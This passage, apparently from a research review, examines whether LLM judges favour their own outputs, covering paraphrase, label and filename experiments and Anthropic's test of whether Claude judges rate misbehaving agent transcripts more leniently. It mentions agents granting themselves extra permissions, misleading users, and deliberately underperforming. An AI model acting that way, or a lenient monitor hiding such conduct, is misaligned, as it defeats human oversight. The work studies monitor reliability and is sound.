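This is good evidence that wording affects a judge more when the text is its own, but the familiarity account predicts the same result, because two unexpected words make a text less predictable, especially to the model that wrote it. Methods for detecting machine-written text rely on this effect, and Mahbub and Feng got the idea for their experiment from it.

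A second disguise had the opposite effect. Each judge paraphrased the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Judges then more often recognised their own answers and voted for them when they were wrong. A preference for familiar wording can't easily explain this, because making the other answer more familiar should have reduced self-preference. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, once the styles matched, judges chose the answer they agreed with. That explains why self-preference persisted, but not why it increased. It may have increased because the paraphrases weakened the other model's argument.

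When a judge favours an answer because it agrees with it, the problem is shared mistakes again. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this experiment with matched wrong answers from other models, and only one of three judges, Llama 4 Scout, still favoured its own. It voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than for the matched ones.

Mahbub and Feng also swapped the explanations, so each model's chosen option came with the other's reasoning. The three stronger judges became more likely to pick the right option when it came with an explanation they had written. The two weaker judges became more likely to pick their own wrong option when it came with the other model's explanation. Mahbub and Feng take the first result as a sign that strong judges recognise and prefer their own writing. But stronger models probably write more convincing explanations,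 and that alone would produce both results.

Their result on code is harder to explain by differences in quality. They took programs written by two Llama models, rewrote them in a different style, and checked that the new versions gave the same results on every test. As judges, both models then recognised their own code less often and judged more accurately when their code was wrong.

### Varying familiarity while holding quality fixed

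*Who Judges Matters* proposes a more direct test: changing how predictable a text is to the judge without changing its quality. One version would start with two equally good answers, one by the judge and one by another model, and rewrite each twice, once in wording familiar to the judge and once in unfamiliar wording. The judge's log-probabilities would show whether the rewriting had changed predictability, and human raters or test cases would check that quality had stayed the same. The scores below are invented to show what two explanations predict.

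| Explanation | Other's answer, unfamiliar | Other's answer, familiar | Own answer, unfamiliar | Own answer, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for predictable text | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Preference for its own ideas, in any wording | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

A real judge could favor both predictable text and its own answers, and the four scores would measure each effect separately. If only predictability mattered, the judge would be applying a general taste, and other models that wrote similarly would still get the bonus after the judge's own family was excluded from the comparison. If the judge scored its own answer higher than an equally predictable answer from another model, familiar wording could not explain the difference.

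Holding quality fixed is the hard part, as Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023. Checks by Mahbub and Feng suggest that changing two words can leave quality intact, but such a small change may not alter the text's predictability enough. Larger rewrites may also change the argument.

Even a perfect rewrite of the other model's answer in wording familiar to the judge couldn't separate a taste for that wording from mistaken recognition. A judge that identifies its own text by its wording would also mistake the rewritten answer for its own, and would raise the same two scores as a judge that likes the wording. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to keep the text fixed and change what the prompt says about its author.

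## Changing only who the judge thinks wrote the text

In a label experiment, a judge scores the same text more than once and only the stated author changes. Suppose a judge gives a summary 6.2 when the prompt attributes it to the judge and 5.9 when the prompt attributes it to another model. The summary's quality, the judge's severity and tastes, and any mistake the judge shares with the real author affect both scores equally, so they cancel when the experimenter subtracts one score from the other. The remaining 0.3 points are the judge's response to the stated author, apart from noise that repeated scoring averages out. The experimenter doesn't need a reference score or a panel.

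A judge might score the same text differently under another author's name because it expects better work from one author than from the other, and relies on that expectation where it is unsure of the quality. This isn't necessarily favouritism. Responding to a name also differs from self-preference in an ordinary evaluation, where the judge sees no author's name.

### True and false labels on the same selections

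In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten judges first scored selections of story ingredients blind. They showed no self-preference on average once the researchers removed the two flat judges. In a second experiment, the prompt described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", without naming any model. Half of these labels were false.

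For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, each with one selection by the judge and one by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two had to be within 0.25 points overall and within one point on each part of the rubric. Each judge had made only 30 selections, so some must have appeared in more than one pair. The judge saw one selection at a time and scored it three times under each of two labels. Across 10 judges, this made 4,800 evaluations (10 judges × 40 pairs × 2 selections × 2 labels × 3 repeats).

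| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Selections the judge made | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Selections another model made | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. The increase was largest for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53), and smaller for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29).

The label effect, unlike the blind self-preference, stays statistically significant when the analysis allows for differences between judges. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and treating their shifts as a sample gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.55. Leaving out the two flat judges raises the estimate slightly, to 0.47.

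The researchers also compared each judge's labelled scores with its blind scores for the same selections.

| Judge | Change under "own" label | Change under "other" label | Gap between labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
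| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six judges raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Claude and DeepSeek only raised scores under the "own" label, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them under the "other" label. On average, the "own" label added 0.15 points and the "other" label subtracted 0.28, so about two thirds of the gap came from lower scores under the "other" label.

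The division into bonus and penalty is less certain than the gap, because the labelled prompt differed from the blind one in more than the label. In the researchers' example, it also included a statement that the selector had picked these ingredients as the most useful for a single story. If that information made judges stricter or more lenient, it would move both columns of changes in the same direction and leave the gap unchanged. This effect might explain why Llama's scores fell under both labels.

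### Why true authorship seemed not to matter

Judges gave nearly the same scores to their own selections and to other models' selections when the label was the same. This doesn't show that they treated their own work fairly, because the matching already ensured similar scores.

Suppose a judge always adds half a point to its own selections. One that deserves 4.5 gets a blind score of 5.0, and the researchers pair it with another model's selection that deserves 5.0 and gets it. When the judge scores both again with labels, it adds the same half point to its own selection, and the two scores are still equal. True authorship appears to have no effect, although the judge has favoured itself throughout. Matching on the other nine judges' scores would have revealed this bias.

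The researchers reasonably use the near-zero difference to check that the matching worked. The label also shifted scores almost equally for both kinds of selection (the two shifts differed by 0.01), which the matching did not guarantee. Either the judges didn't detect which labels were false, or detecting this didn't change the label's effect on their scores.

### Expectation or favouritism

When the judge is a leading model, there is some reason to expect an unnamed "other language model" to be weaker. If the originality of a set of story ingredients is hard to assess, the judge might therefore score its own work more generously, as a teacher might give a strong pupil the benefit of the doubt.

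If judges held accurate expectations of this kind, those that made the best selections should have responded most to the label, but they didn't. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the lowest raw self-other gap in the blind experiment and the largest response to the label. Across the ten judges, the correlation between the blind gap and the response to the label was −.14. Judges could still be acting on an expectation, but not one that their own blind scores support.

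The researchers then repeated the experiment with research proposals. The ten models wrote three proposals on each of three topics, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't one of the judges, rewrote all 90 in a uniform style. The judges scored the proposals from 1 to 10, and the researchers formed 85 pairs of proposals whose blind overall scores differed by at most half a point.

| Part of the review form | Effect of the "own" label |
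|---|---|
| Overall | +0.196 |
| Novelty | +0.244 |
| Excitement | +0.206 |
| Expected effectiveness | +0.047 (not significant) |
| Feasibility | −0.116 |

A judge that simply favoured itself would raise every score, so the fall in feasibility needs another explanation. Reviewers often trade novelty against feasibility, and a proposal that looks bolder may also look harder to carry out. The label could then raise the novelty score directly and lower the feasibility score as a result. The overall shift was also smaller here, at about 2% of the scale's range compared with 7% for the story ingredients.

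### Labels that name a model

A judge may score a text differently because of the reputation of the model named as its author. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for ten titles. Each model then chose the best post for each title and rated all the posts for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The models judged the posts without labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels.

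When the posts carried their true labels, the share of Claude's votes that went to its own posts rose from 46.7% to 60%, while Gemini's share for its own posts fell from 45.3% to 11.3%. Other judges reacted to the two names in much the same way, which weakens the impression that Claude favours itself and Gemini is biased against itself. ChatGPT's share for Claude's posts rose by 11 percentage points, so only about 2 of Claude's 13 extra points were specific to Claude as a judge. This comparison is the column contrast applied to a name instead of a text. With the true labels showing, ChatGPT gave Gemini's posts 1.3% of its votes and Claude gave them none. Gemini's share for its own posts fell further than theirs partly because the other two had given Gemini only 7% to 12% to begin with.

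Votes shifted by up to 50 points between conditions, and ratings by up to 12. The votes exaggerate the effect of any one label, because all three posts change labels at once and a post can gain votes when a competitor gets a less popular label. The sample was small, at 30 posts, and Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests.

Their examples don't fit their conclusion that, under one set of false labels, judges consistently favoured the posts they believed to be their own. Gemini gave 51% of its votes to its own posts when they were labelled as Claude's, and Claude gave 54% to its own posts when they were labelled as ChatGPT's.

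Anthropic runs a label test on its own models because it relies on Claude to review transcripts of other Claude models' behaviour, and a lenient judge could hide unsafe conduct. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes the test. The judge reads artificial records of an AI agent at work, some of which show the agent doing something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. Anthropic tells the judge that the agent was either Claude or another leading model, and the judge scores how safely the agent behaved. A small model that isn't among the judges produced all the records, so the judges can't be recognising their own work.

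Claude Haiku 4.5 scored records more leniently when they were attributed to Claude, especially when the system prompt identified the judge as Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell in between, with noticeable favouritism in three of the test's four variants. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.1 and not significantly different from zero.

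Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results for newer models on the four variants, which differ in whether the judge is told that it is Claude and whether it can reason before scoring. Opus 4.8 showed no measurable bias in any variant, while Opus 4.7 had a small but significant bias that reached 0.4 in one variant.

An average shift of 0.4 is relatively small on a ten-point scale, as Anthropic says, but it could matter more when what happens next depends on a cut-off. When Anthropic had Sonnet 4.6 search for deliberate underperformance by Mythos Preview, a researcher read only the transcripts that scored above 1 out of 10 for underperformance or above 3 for general concern. If scores are whole numbers, an average shift of 0.4 could mean that four transcripts in ten move by one point.

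As with the blog posts, Claude's reputation could affect the scores in this test. Judges from other developers might also assume that Claude behaves more safely than an unnamed competitor. Giving those judges the same records and labels would show how much of the leniency is specific to Claude judges.

### Why label studies disagree

The largest test of named labels found almost no preference for the judge's own name. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) used four documents that Popov had written, including an exam answer and an article about junior chess in Wales. Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed. It was either neutral or ended in "from" followed by Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or one of two human names. Each judge scored each document under each filename 152 times, for 10,944 scores in all. Popov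 registered his hypotheses in advance.

The results depend on what the judge's own name is compared with. The last column below is the sum of the other two.

| Judge | Rival names against no name | Own name against rival names | Own name against no name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.28 | −0.10 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.18 | +0.05 | −0.13 |

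When a judge's scores for text under its own name are compared with its scores under a neutral filename, Claude seems to favour itself and Gemini seems to mark itself down. Both results reverse when the comparison is with rival names, because Claude raised its scores for any AI model's name and Gemini lowered them. Rival names are the better baseline, since a judge that treats all AI names alike is applying a general rule. Each name's reputation still affects this comparison, but averaging over the three judges cancels that effect, just as averaging raw gaps over a complete table cancels differences in quality. The average gap between a judge's own name and rival names is then −0.03.

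The effect of the name depends on the text. Claude scored the exam answer 0.75 points higher under its own name than under rival names, but it scored a chapter of a popular book 0.56 lower and the chess article 0.49 lower. The published confidence interval for Claude's average of −0.10 is narrow (−0.14 to −0.06) because it covers only these four documents. If we treat them as a sample of possible documents, the interval runs from about −1.1 to +0.9. A study of a single document could therefore have found strong favouritism or the opposite, depending on whether it used the exam answer or the book chapter.

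To check this on more texts, Popov ran a second experiment with 90 texts written by models from the three developers. The particular text accounted for a little over a third of the variation in label effects for GPT and Gemini, and more than four fifths for Claude. Judges' preference for certain numbers might partly explain this. Three scores, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.8, made up 76% of Claude's replies in the first experiment. A label could easily change the score of a text that falls between two of these numbers, but would have no effect on one that clearly fits a single number.

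The way the text reaches the judge can also change how naming an author affects the score. Popov gave the exam answer to Claude Sonnet 5.5 in three ways. When he sent the text directly through a model-access service, adding Claude's name raised the score from 3.56 to 4.25. When a Claude Opus model passed the text on to Sonnet, the name made almost no difference (5.57 and 5.58). When Sonnet opened the document as an uploaded file, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. Popov tested one document with one judge, and the surrounding instructions and tools changed too, so the results suggest only that it is risky to generalise from a single set-up.

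The wording of the label may also explain why judges responded so much more to "your own selection" than to a filename. "Your own" refers to the judge explicitly, whereas a name can have this effect only if the judge recognises it as its own. The reminder strengthened Haiku 4.5's favouritism, which suggests that this recognition isn't automatic. A small response to a name could therefore mean either that the judge is impartial or that it didn't recognise the name.

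### What a label effect implies for blind scoring

When the judge sees no label, it can respond to authorship only by working out who wrote the text. If a guess has the same effect as being told, the resulting self-preference would be

(share of own texts that the judge takes for its own − share of others' texts that it takes for its own) × label effect

A judge that labels 70% of its own texts and 30% of other models' texts as its own, and has a label effect of 0.43, would favour itself by (0.7 − 0.3) × 0.43 = 0.17 points. The bias would be the full 0.43 if the judge recognised its texts perfectly and zero if it couldn't recognise them at all.

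Popov's second experiment measured blind self-preference and the label effect on the same texts. For blind self-preference, he took the score a judge gave its own family's texts under a neutral filename and subtracted the score an additive model predicts from the six off-diagonal scores. For the label effect, he compared the scores the judge gave those texts under its own name and under rival names.

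| Judge | Self-preference with a neutral filename | Effect of own name on own family's texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.28 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.55 | +0.16 |

By the formula, even perfect recognition would explain less than a third of Gemini's self-preference and about a twentieth of GPT's. This could be an underestimate if the filenames affected the judges' scores less than their own recognition would. The judges might also have recognised their texts whatever the filename, in which case the label would have had little further effect. But they can't have done so with the documents Popov wrote himself, where Gemini's response to its own name was only 0.05.

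Most of the blind self-preference of GPT and Gemini therefore probably has another source. Each judge may have a general taste that matches its own writing, or it may score on a flat or steep scale. A table of only three models can't rule out the scale explanation.

The story ingredients gave the reverse result, a large response to labels and no average self-preference without them. A judge's response to labels therefore doesn't reliably predict how it scores blind, and a good result on one test doesn't make the other unnecessary. Hiding the author's name is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and removes the response to stated authorship. The evaluator also has to remove names from filenames, other metadata and the text itself.

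In some evaluations, the judge can tell who wrote the text without a label, such as when a model reviews work it produced earlier in the same conversation. Experiments have found that judges rate a text more leniently when it appears in their own earlier turn than when they are told they wrote it. A judge that passes a test like Anthropic's, which uses stated labels, may therefore still be lenient when it checks its own work in the same conversation. Moving the text to a new conversation without naming its author removes that cue.
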